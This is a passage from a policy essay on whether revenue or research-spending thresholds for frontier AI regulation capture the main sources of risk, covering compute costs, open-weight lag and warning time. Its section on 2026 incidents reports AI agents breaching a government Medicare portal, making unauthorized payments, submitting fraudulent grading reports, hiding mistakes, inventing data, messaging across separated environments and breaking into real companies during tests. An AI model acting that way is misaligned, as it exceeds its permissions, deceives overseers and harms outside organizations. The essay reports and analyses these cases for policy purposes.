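Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, which is less than 1% of that bill. McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took fewer operations than that. Even if Anthropic had trained ten models with 10^26 operations each in those six months, the final runs would have cost $700 million, or about 8% of the bill. Chips may have cost more than Heim and Koessler assumed, and a few runs may have been much larger, but final runs are still unlikely to have been the main expense. Research compute as a whole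 cost more than $4.4 billion in half a year, over four times Ball and Ramakrishnan's yearly trigger.

It is less clear how Anthropic divides its research compute. In September 2026 the company proposed several public metrics in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and included a snapshot of its own figures. Safety work took about 6% of its research compute in the week of July 13–20, and research driven by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure separates final runs from experiments, and a single week can be unusual if a large run is under way.

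A follower may be able to skip much of this spending. Suppose Alder tests 20 new methods at $50 million each, finds one that works and uses it in a final training run that costs $100 million. Alder has spent $1.1 billion. If Dogwood learns which method worked, it can train the same model for $100 million. The trigger then covers Alder but not Dogwood, whose budget is small only because Alder already paid for the tests.

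Developers have become much more secretive about such results. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. They expected methods to spread mainly when employees changed companies or when several companies made the same discovery independently.

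### A model with two developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown wanted to know what cheaper training does to the distance between large and small developers. Their model has two steps:

- b = f_h(i): spending i dollars on training buys b operations.
- p = f_a(b): those operations produce a model with performance p.

The first function improves as chips get cheaper, and the second as algorithms get better. Together they determine the performance a developer gets for its money. Over time, a given level of performance costs less, so small developers can reach what the leaders had before. The paper calls this the access effect. For example, training a program to classify pictures in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, which takes the leaders further, and the paper calls this the performance effect.

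In a hypothetical example, one developer, Maple, spends $500 million a year on training compute, and another, Fern, spends $50 million. Both get the sixfold yearly gain from algorithms that Ho and colleagues estimated and the 1.4-fold gain from chips assumed earlier, so each dollar buys 8.4 times as much as it did the year before. In this example, every tenfold increase in what a developer's money buys adds ten points to its model's score.

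| Year | Maple's score | Fern's score | Maple's lead | Maple's lead on a test with a maximum of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 59 | 49 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 68 | 58 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 78 | 68 | 10 | 0 |

Fern passes Maple's starting score early in the second year, but Maple is still ten points ahead. Fern's capability lag is the time it takes for a dollar to go ten times as far:

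lag = log(budget ratio) / log(yearly efficiency gain) = log(10) / log(8.4) = 1.08 years

That lag is about 13 months. If algorithms improved only 1.9-fold a year, the slowest rate in the earlier comparison, it would be 28 months. Faster algorithmic progress therefore shortens the follower's wait, even though Maple still has ten times the compute.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets efficiency gains at the same time, and that developers have only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop each assumption. In their example, if Maple doubles its budget every year and Fern doesn't, the lag grows from 13 months to 16 over the following year. If Maple also had private methods that made its training three times as efficient from the start, Fern would need 19 months to match Maple's first model.

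The third assumption has the opposite effect. If Fern can download a model or learn from Maple's answers, it may need only a tenth as much compute to match Maple, which would cancel Maple's entire advantage. In the experiments on reusing earlier agents, savings were that large for matching an existing agent but much smaller for surpassing it. If the same holds for Fern, it would follow Maple closely without taking the lead.

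So the leader loses its lead if performance reaches a ceiling, as in the last column, or if extra compute soon stops improving performance much. It also loses its lead if its parameters become public or someone steals them, or if Fern raises enough money to match its budget. Then Fern becomes a large spender, and a spending trigger would cover it.

Progress can reach a practical ceiling as well as a technical one, when a better model no longer improves the product. If a voice assistant already understands every command it needs to, a model that makes fewer mistakes on rare words adds nothing. The leading companies in such a market may keep their customers in other ways, for instance by building the assistant into products people already use, but a trigger based on size would then track market power instead of capability.

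### How long the lag is

Researchers usually measure the lag by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time. For each major open-weight release, he found the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well and counted the days between them.

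On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2, led with 368.

The lag depends on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its parameters came out on November 4, and the lag grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. The lag is also the time since a closed model was at 337, not a prediction of when Moonshot will reach 368.

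The lag is longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Raschka measured the lag the same way but used a general index, and a model can be further behind on one index than on the other. Barry's comparison also came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro, so timing may explain part of the difference between the two results.

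Epoch AI's general index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026 and a gap of eight points. The index's top score has recently risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. A gap can therefore look smaller in months than in points, especially if the leaders have just released a much better model.

*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks, which developers can see, and by eight to ten months on private ones. An index built from public benchmarks will understate the lag if open-weight developers tune their models for those tests more than closed developers do, or if open models are weaker on unfamiliar problems.

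Forecasts that the gap will soon close deserve some caution. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. Task length has doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Dborin's *Prediction* had already used a measure of the gap similar to Raschka's to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days.

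Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, gives a wider range in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*. He thinks open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind and finds it remarkable that companies with far smaller budgets have kept the gap so stable.

Their closeness is hard to explain with the simplest version of Pilz, Heim and Brown's model. If a dollar goes 8.4 times as far each year, a lag of 93 days corresponds to a budget ratio of only about 1.7, and a lag of ten months to about 6. Either the followers spend a large fraction of what the leaders do on training, or they save money by learning from the leaders' models and methods, or both. Final runs are a small part of the leaders' costs, so a company could nearly match those runs while spending far less in total.

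The measurements cover only released models. Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A regulator interested in who reaches a capability first would want the labs' internal dates, and the lag measured from those could be much longer.

### Who the followers are

Some open-weight developers are large companies. Ergo comes from Amazon, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists releases from Meta and Alibaba, along with Nvidia's Nemotron models. A revenue trigger would cover any of these companies within the law's jurisdiction, and a research-spending trigger probably would too. The same list includes younger companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Even these have more financial backing than Dogwood. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot's investors include Alibaba.

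Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world, but its Ergo model may well be below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, Amazon would have had to train it on about 300 trillion tokens to reach the threshold in pre-training alone, over eight times the 36 trillion implied by the figures for Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model. Reinforcement learning would add to Ergo's total.

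It is harder to tell whether Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover Moonshot, which developed the best open-weight model. If Moonshot spends less than $1 billion a year on research, it would be exempt. With a three-month lag, the trigger would then cover a given capability for about three months before an exempt developer matched it. How much that matters depends on the harm a model with that capability can do.

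In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert thinks the gap's long-term path depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue from AI pays for further investment. He also thinks closed developers may gain a clear technical advantage by training their models directly on user feedback. A company that releases its model for others to run gets less of that feedback and revenue.

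### Who has the chips

The largest AI developers use a minority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated how much each had at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, based on the electric power capacity it disclosed. Chip makers had sold about 20 million worldwide, but new chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI therefore had about 10–15% of the compute in operation.

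OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20–30% of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta together owned roughly a third, but they use many of those chips for advertising, recommendations or cloud customers. Their frontier labs may have had about half of that third. The five developers with the most compute therefore probably had less than half of the world's total. These estimates are tentative, particularly for Google and Meta, which don't publish how much of their compute goes to their frontier labs.

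Many other companies could get enough chips for one large run. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, $70 million rents about 39 million hours on an H100. A cluster of 50,000 such chips, about 0.3% of those running at the end of 2025, could do 10^26 operations in roughly a month. A newcomer would find it much harder to pay for a research program on the scale of Anthropic's.

The leading developers' share of the world's AI computing power is probably rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if the top two developers start with 20% of the stock and keep growing at those rates, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They would then have no more chips to take over from others, and could grow only as fast as the industry built new ones. From then on,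 the followers might find it easier to close the gap, if they could still get chips.

More recent figures support the same conclusion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A dollar usually buys more computation each year, so the leaders' computing capacity has probably grown even faster than their spending.

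The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. A small developer with a fixed budget could then afford fewer operations than the year before, whereas the example assumes a steady 1.4-fold improvement.

However, compute doesn't determine how the top developers rank. Anthropic's cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet an Anthropic model led Raschka's comparison in December 2026. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute without holding a clear lead. xAI had one of the world's largest clusters and agreed to rent it, along with part of a second one, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Amazon's best open-weight model was six months behind.

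A developer-level trigger only has to cover all the leaders and doesn't have to rank them, so this is less of a problem than it seems. Anthropic's history is more worrying. In 2023 it spent less than $500 million on compute, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger might have missed it unless its other research costs were high or it planned to spend much more. But at fourfold annual growth, its compute spending alone would have passed $1 billion the next year, well before it led the index. Anthropic became a leader by becoming a large spender, and a newcomer that followed the same path would trigger the law before it became a leader.

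### AI systems that help build their successors

The leaders may be gaining an advantage that doesn't depend only on chips. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

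In the main analysis, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

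*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance alone would have raised it by about 80%, but if the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, AI's contribution is about 24%. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

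Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, which suggests it thinks some of its methods are worth copying. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could see it.

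Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires that its models be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it already has. METR's companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

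When researchers work faster, overall progress speeds up by less, because experiments still need chips and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess that employees would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double, and cites another model that implies about eight times. Anthropic's estimate was far higher, at roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. A company with many researchers but few chips might therefore gain less from the same AI assistant than a company with more chips.

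None of these measurements compares Anthropic's acceleration with a follower's, and that comparison matters most for the lead. Suppose Fern is three months behind Maple, and Maple's pace doubles today while Fern's stays the same. After a year, Fern will be seven and a half months behind. If Fern instead gets equally good assistants three months after Maple and its pace doubles too, it will still be three months behind at the end of the year. But Maple's lead in capability will have doubled, because three months of progress at the new pace equals six months at the old one.

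The short lags of 2026 look more like the second case. According to Raschka, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Anthropic's acceleration hadn't visibly lengthened the gap between released models. Two models from one company are not much evidence, though, and Moonshot is among the companies that Anthropic and American agencies accuse of copying Claude's capabilities.

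Followers can also pay to use the leaders' models in their own research once those models are on sale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month. If that continues, AI assistance will become a large part of a frontier developer's research spending, and a trigger based on research spending would count it.

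The leaders could instead keep their best models for internal use. Followers could not then use those models as assistants or copy their answers, and the gap between released models would no longer reliably show the gap between the companies.

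## Whether the largest firms remain the main source of frontier risk

A company that keeps its best model for internal use can still cause harm with it, and a company months behind the frontier can cause harm by publishing a model that anyone can download. A trigger based on company size handles the private model much better than the published one. A developer can be a source of frontier risk in at least four ways:

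- **First creation:** it trains the first model with some dangerous capability.
- **Internal use:** it runs powerful models inside the company, for research, testing or its own business.
- **Mass dependence:** it runs systems that millions of people and organizations rely on.
- **Spread:** it makes a dangerous capability that already exists available to almost anyone.

Company size is a fairly good predictor of first creation, internal use and mass dependence, for different reasons, but a poor predictor of spread.

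### Which risks grow with the company

The largest firms will probably be the first to reach new capabilities for as long as doing so takes a large research program. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that who gets there first matters because some dangers, such as a model learning to deceive its developer, may arise during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to measure and few people outside the company can look for them. The prediction fails if a company like Elm, with a modest budget and one very large training run, reaches a capability before Alder does.

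Larger companies can make more internal use of their models because they have the chips to run more copies on more tasks, which creates more chances for something to go wrong. The danger may also come from how a developer combines its systems. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a very capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Neither poses much of a threat alone, but together they might. In another, a model with aims its developer didn't intend helps to build the next models or guard the company's computers, so one fault spreads throughout the company.

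The number of users is the best measure of size for mass dependence. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a system that hundreds of millions of people use to a very large bank. If an attacker hid instructions in web pages that the system's agents read, businesses across the economy could suffer failures at the same time, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities. Research spending is a weaker measure here, because a company like Juniper can serve a huge number of customers while spending little on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier companies, or firms acting for them, to keep control of most of the widely used systems.

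A developer can release an open-weight model with a single upload. After that, the developer needs no customers, chips or staff for the model to keep circulating. Amazon, Meta and Alibaba all publish open-weight models, but a developer does not have to be large to do so.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner separates policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed level of capability. Only a fixed level gets cheaper to reach, and a fixed level is enough to help a novice attack a power grid or make smallpox. A trigger that covers the biggest spenders targets the frontier, so it misses smaller companies once they can afford to reach that level.

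### The incidents of 2026

The public record for 2026 is mostly about internal use. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by October 16. Most dated from May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. One of the AI models that OpenAI uses to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

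*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in some of the earlier cases, models concealed mistakes, invented missing data or exchanged messages across training environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, presumably 2025, whereas Forlini dates the earliest of the 19 to January.

The case with the largest political consequences was the June 18 breach of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents the government later released. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from one agency, the agent broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The government said the agent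 had not accessed personal information, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of runs. On September 10 the company emailed an address for public tips, and the agency's staff found the message about a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long. The company has since apologized.

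In May, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The exercise used a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and Irregular had mistakenly left an internet connection open (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular's tests also led to similar breaches by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

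Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems. In all four, a test environment that was supposed to be offline had an internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July, and the website marked it as spam.

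OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all large enough that a $1 billion research trigger would almost certainly cover them, so the record fits the idea that internal use is a risk of large firms. The record also supports putting duties on the whole company, because a law that applied only to released models above a compute threshold would have missed much of it. Several of the models were unreleased, and Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models.

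But two of the organizations running the tests, Irregular and the AI Security Institute, don't develop frontier models, so a developer-level trigger wouldn't cover them directly, although the law could make developers responsible for how contractors test their models. Many security experts told Fried and Sabin that basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. OpenAI blamed both weak controls and models that had improved faster than it expected. A small company with weak controls and an equally capable agent could have the same accident.

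The largest firms may soon stop being the main source of frontier risk. In October, open-weight models were about six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking. If that lag holds, models as good at hacking as the best closed ones of May and June 2026 will be available to download around the end of the year. Hacking skill isn't the same as a tendency to misuse it, but after that point, differences in skill will no longer confine hacking incidents to the largest developers.

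The record contains much less evidence about mass dependence. The closest case I can point to is OpenAI agents leaking 53 images from ChatGPT users online, which Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, mentions among that month's disclosures. It was a privacy failure, far short of the economy-wide breakdown that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind.

### Who looks, and who tells

Large companies also dominate the incident record because they search harder and disclose more. Anthropic found three incidents in an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed, from tests with internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, without finding another case as serious. Few small developers have that many transcripts or could afford to search them.

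Suppose two companies, Alder and Dogwood, run agents that cause a serious incident once in a million runs. Alder makes 100 million runs and checks them all, so it should have 100 incidents and find every one. Dogwood makes one million runs and checks 1% of them, so it should have one incident, with a 1% chance of finding it. Alder should therefore have 100 times as many incidents as Dogwood, but the expected ratio in the published record is 10,000 to one.

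Even in this example, the larger company causes far more incidents, so the bias doesn't overturn the link between size and internal use, though it makes the link look much stronger than it is. Estimating its actual strength would require incident rates per run from companies of different sizes, checked in the same way.

Companies also decide what to publish. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide disclosure standard existed, and it adopted its own, which allows six business days for simple cases and longer for others. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's breaches, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, according to Mills's unnamed sources. Some came from tests meant to provoke bad behavior,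 and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. The 19 published cases are thus a small selection made by OpenAI.

Outsiders also watch the largest firms more closely. The research lab Transluce reported failed attempts to hack a Canadian government archive in May and June. According to ABC News, Transluce noticed that the tactics matched earlier activity it had traced to OpenAI, but it wasn't confident enough to attribute these attempts. Investigators would have no such history to compare with if the agent came from an obscure company.

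### What open-weight models add

For risk from the spread of models, the evidence is biased in the opposite direction. A company that runs its own model can search its records for misuse, but it has no records to search once people run the model on their own computers. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models on local hardware have ended any hope of detecting people who use them to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or of enforcing safeguards against them. This is convincing about detection by the developer, but the argument is based on how the software works and doesn't show how many people try or how much help they get. Police can still look for purchases of materials, and a would-be attacker still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in one.

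The evidence on biological capability is indirect. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that society should already be preparing for such help to become widely available. The longest estimate of the general lag is 18 months, so open-weight models have probably caught up with OpenAI's early-2025 models in general ability. They may still have less biological ability, because developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers would get much better evidence than any general score provides by testing novices on harmless laboratory tasks with and without an open-weight model whose safeguards have been removed.

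The cyber evidence is more direct because the lag on hacking comes from an index of hacking ability. But the index measures what models can do in tests, not how many attackers use open-weight models or whether they would have succeeded without them.

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation after officials claimed that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Nvidia organized an open letter defending open-weight models, which OpenAI and Google joined a few days later. Anthropic did not sign but said it opposed a ban. Techdirt's Mike Masnick accused it of wanting to forbid everything that makes such models useful.

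Masnick, a committed opponent of restrictions, doubts the claim about Fable 5 because the model had been out for so short a time. He says the two sides argued mainly about theft, Chinese influence and competition. The letter emphasizes lower costs and customers' freedom from depending on a single supplier. These arguments don't establish how dangerous the models are. Several participants also had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

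The dispute does show why a size trigger is not well suited to limiting the spread of dangerous models. A rule on publishing such models would apply to any publisher, whatever its size. An American spending trigger, even one low enough to include Moonshot, would be hard to enforce against a company in China, and it couldn't be used to recall copies people had already downloaded.

### Necessary but not sufficient

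Ball and Ramakrishnan's critics object that dangerous capabilities may spread widely. Models far behind the frontier could then help many people make biological weapons, and a law covering only the largest firms would miss most of the developers whose models posed the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this objection "perhaps more concerning" than the worry that companies would split up to stay under the trigger.

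They reply that such a law would be necessary even if it weren't adequate. This depends on frontier companies continuing to pose distinctive risks. Some of these risks would be different in kind, such as a sophisticated model scheming against its developer during training. Others would be different in degree. For example, the best agents might make a biological attack easier than older models could.

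I think that reply is right about first creation and internal use, which don't disappear just because other companies have older models. It is weaker on spread. A law that is necessary for one risk can be nearly useless against another. If spread became the larger danger, the largest firms would no longer be the main source of frontier risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for what to do about everyone other than the largest firms. If only a manageable number of companies behind the frontier were building dangerous systems, a second law with a lower size trigger might cover them, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict controls on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure, partly with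 frontier models.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems developers build, and who gets them, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such control also blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore urge governments to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

The control of nuclear weapons, the usual example of success, mostly supports the sceptics. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting their spread took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then, the limits were only somewhat enforceable, and they worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium required kept falling, until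 inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it. She thinks AI is like this, since work that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

### Six months' warning

Toner proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", the limited time between learning what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and the point when they can do it. Governments and companies can use that time to strengthen their defences. In cybersecurity, they could help operators of power and water systems prepare for AI-driven attacks and build the newest models into defensive software. In biology, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Toner says she is no expert in either field and offers these as illustrations.

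Suppose Alder's internal tests on March 1, 2027 show that its new model can carry out a serious attack on a power company without expert help. The law covers Alder and requires it to tell a regulator within 15 days. Dogwood, which the law exempts, publishes an open-weight model that can do the same on September 1, 184 days after Alder's tests.

The law didn't stop Dogwood, but it may have helped in the meantime. From March 16 the regulator could warn power companies and help them find the flaws that Alder's model exploits. Alder had to keep the capability behind safeguards and guard the model's parameters and answers, which Dogwood might otherwise have used to catch up sooner. The regulator also had time to prepare a test that it could run on Dogwood's model the day it came out.

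Alder might have done much of this voluntarily, so the law mainly adds a faster and more dependable warning. The Medicare breach is a rough example of a slow warning. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, and up to 55 of those days passed before its security team had documented it. The table shows how much time defenders would have after a 15-day or an 84-day delay. Its two shorter intervals are the lags of the best open-weight model in December and November 2026.

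| Interval before an exempt developer catches up | Time left if the warning takes 15 days | Time left if the warning takes 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| 184 days | 169 days | 100 days |
| 93 days | 78 days | 9 days |
| 64 days | 49 days | None (the warning comes 20 days late) |

Those lags start when a closed model goes on sale. If Alder tests a model for two months before selling it and immediately reports what it finds, defenders get those two months as well. A duty to report capabilities found in internal models could therefore add more time than a modest change in the trigger. The duty would add no time if Alder had to report only at release.

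How useful the warning time is depends on the threat. A power company with enough staff could fix known software flaws in 169 days, and might make a start in 49, but a universal flu vaccine would probably take longer than that to develop. Someone also has to act on the warning, and preparing a whole industry would take far longer than responding to one flaw. After OpenAI's email, Australia's agency took five days to confirm a single flaw in one portal, and the prime minister's office did not know for nine days.

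Toner thinks better forecasting can start the buffer earlier, and limited measures to delay a capability's spread can end it later. A law for the largest firms can help with both by requiring them to test for dangerous capabilities and protect their models from theft. She doesn't extend the argument to the danger of humans losing control of AI systems, because societies have long adapted to the misuse of new tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Early warning of that danger might not be enough, so a law covering first creation and internal use would need to prevent the harm.

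If the interval shrinks to a few weeks, regulators would still learn from the law's disclosures what is coming, but they could do little with the information except respond to attacks. Defences would have to be in place before anyone knew exactly which capability they were for. The buffer could even disappear. Toner worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A covered company might discover it first, since such companies employ many of the people who look for these techniques, but anyone else who worked it out could immediately use it on a model they had already downloaded.

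## How developer-level triggers go out of date

A company has a duty to give early warning only while the law covers it, and a revenue or spending threshold can go out of date just as a compute threshold can. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a comment on California's plans, warns that numerical thresholds are particularly at risk of becoming obsolete. Its example is training compute, but the warning applies equally to thresholds of $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

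### Growth that has nothing to do with risk

Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold a little every year. At 3% inflation, a $500 million revenue threshold set today would be worth $372 million in today's money after ten years, so companies could cross it without growing in real terms.

Bank regulators have complained about this for some time. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, objects in *Modernizing supervision and regulation* (2026) that banks with stable growth and unchanged risk keep crossing fixed asset thresholds and becoming subject to stricter rules. Her examples include the Fed's $100 billion threshold for a large bank, which applies regardless of the bank's business. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, gives much the same reason for updating its own thresholds in *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*.

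Growth in the AI industry makes fixed dollar thresholds go out of date far faster than inflation does. Anthropic's compute bill was under $500 million for all of 2023 and is now $1 billion about every nine days. As their budgets grow, developers well behind the leaders will also pass a $1 billion threshold.

Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, as fast as the largest training runs have historically grown. Ball and Ramakrishnan's expectation that spending would change more slowly than models therefore looks wrong for at least one leading company. An advantage of a spending trigger is that growth moves the leading companies further above it, so growth can only make it cover too many companies. A 10^26 compute threshold, by contrast, already misses some of Anthropic's models.

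### Revenue without AI research, and research without revenue

A revenue test used alone would cover many companies that do no AI research. Every company in the Fortune 1000, the largest American firms by revenue, has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Airbnb's case showed that even a combined trigger can cover such a company if it fine-tunes a large enough model. The trigger could cover more ordinary businesses as more of them adapt models for their own use.

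a16z's *What counts as an AI startup*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, still prefers revenue to training cost. It argues that revenue shows when a product has reached the market, while training cost is almost impossible to measure once developers build on each other's models. The firm invests in start-ups that a revenue test would exempt. Its argument is reasonable for risks that grow with the number of users, but a developer can train a dangerous model, or lose one to thieves, before it has any customers.

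A revenue trigger wouldn't cover an AI company that reached the frontier before selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product. A trigger set at $1 billion in annual research spending might not cover it either, because $3 billion spread evenly over four years is only $750 million a year.

A lower spending threshold would cover these companies sooner. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. But the second condition is itself a training-cost threshold, so it weakens as training gets cheaper. With sixfold yearly gains from algorithms and 1.4-fold gains from chips, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost less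 than $5 million in about 17 months. A company that spent less than $5 million on each model could then match today's $100 million model and still be exempt, however large its total research budget.

### Two thresholds over time

Suppose a law sets a $500 million revenue threshold and a $1 billion research threshold and never updates them. Revenue and research spending grow by 5% a year at ordinary companies and double every year at AI developers. Four invented companies then reach the thresholds at very different times:

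| Company | Revenue today | Passes $500 million | Research spending today | Passes $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch, a retail chain that fine-tunes models | $20 billion | Already above | $10 million | After 94 years |
| Linden, an ordinary software maker | $300 million | After 10.5 years | $20 million | After 80 years |
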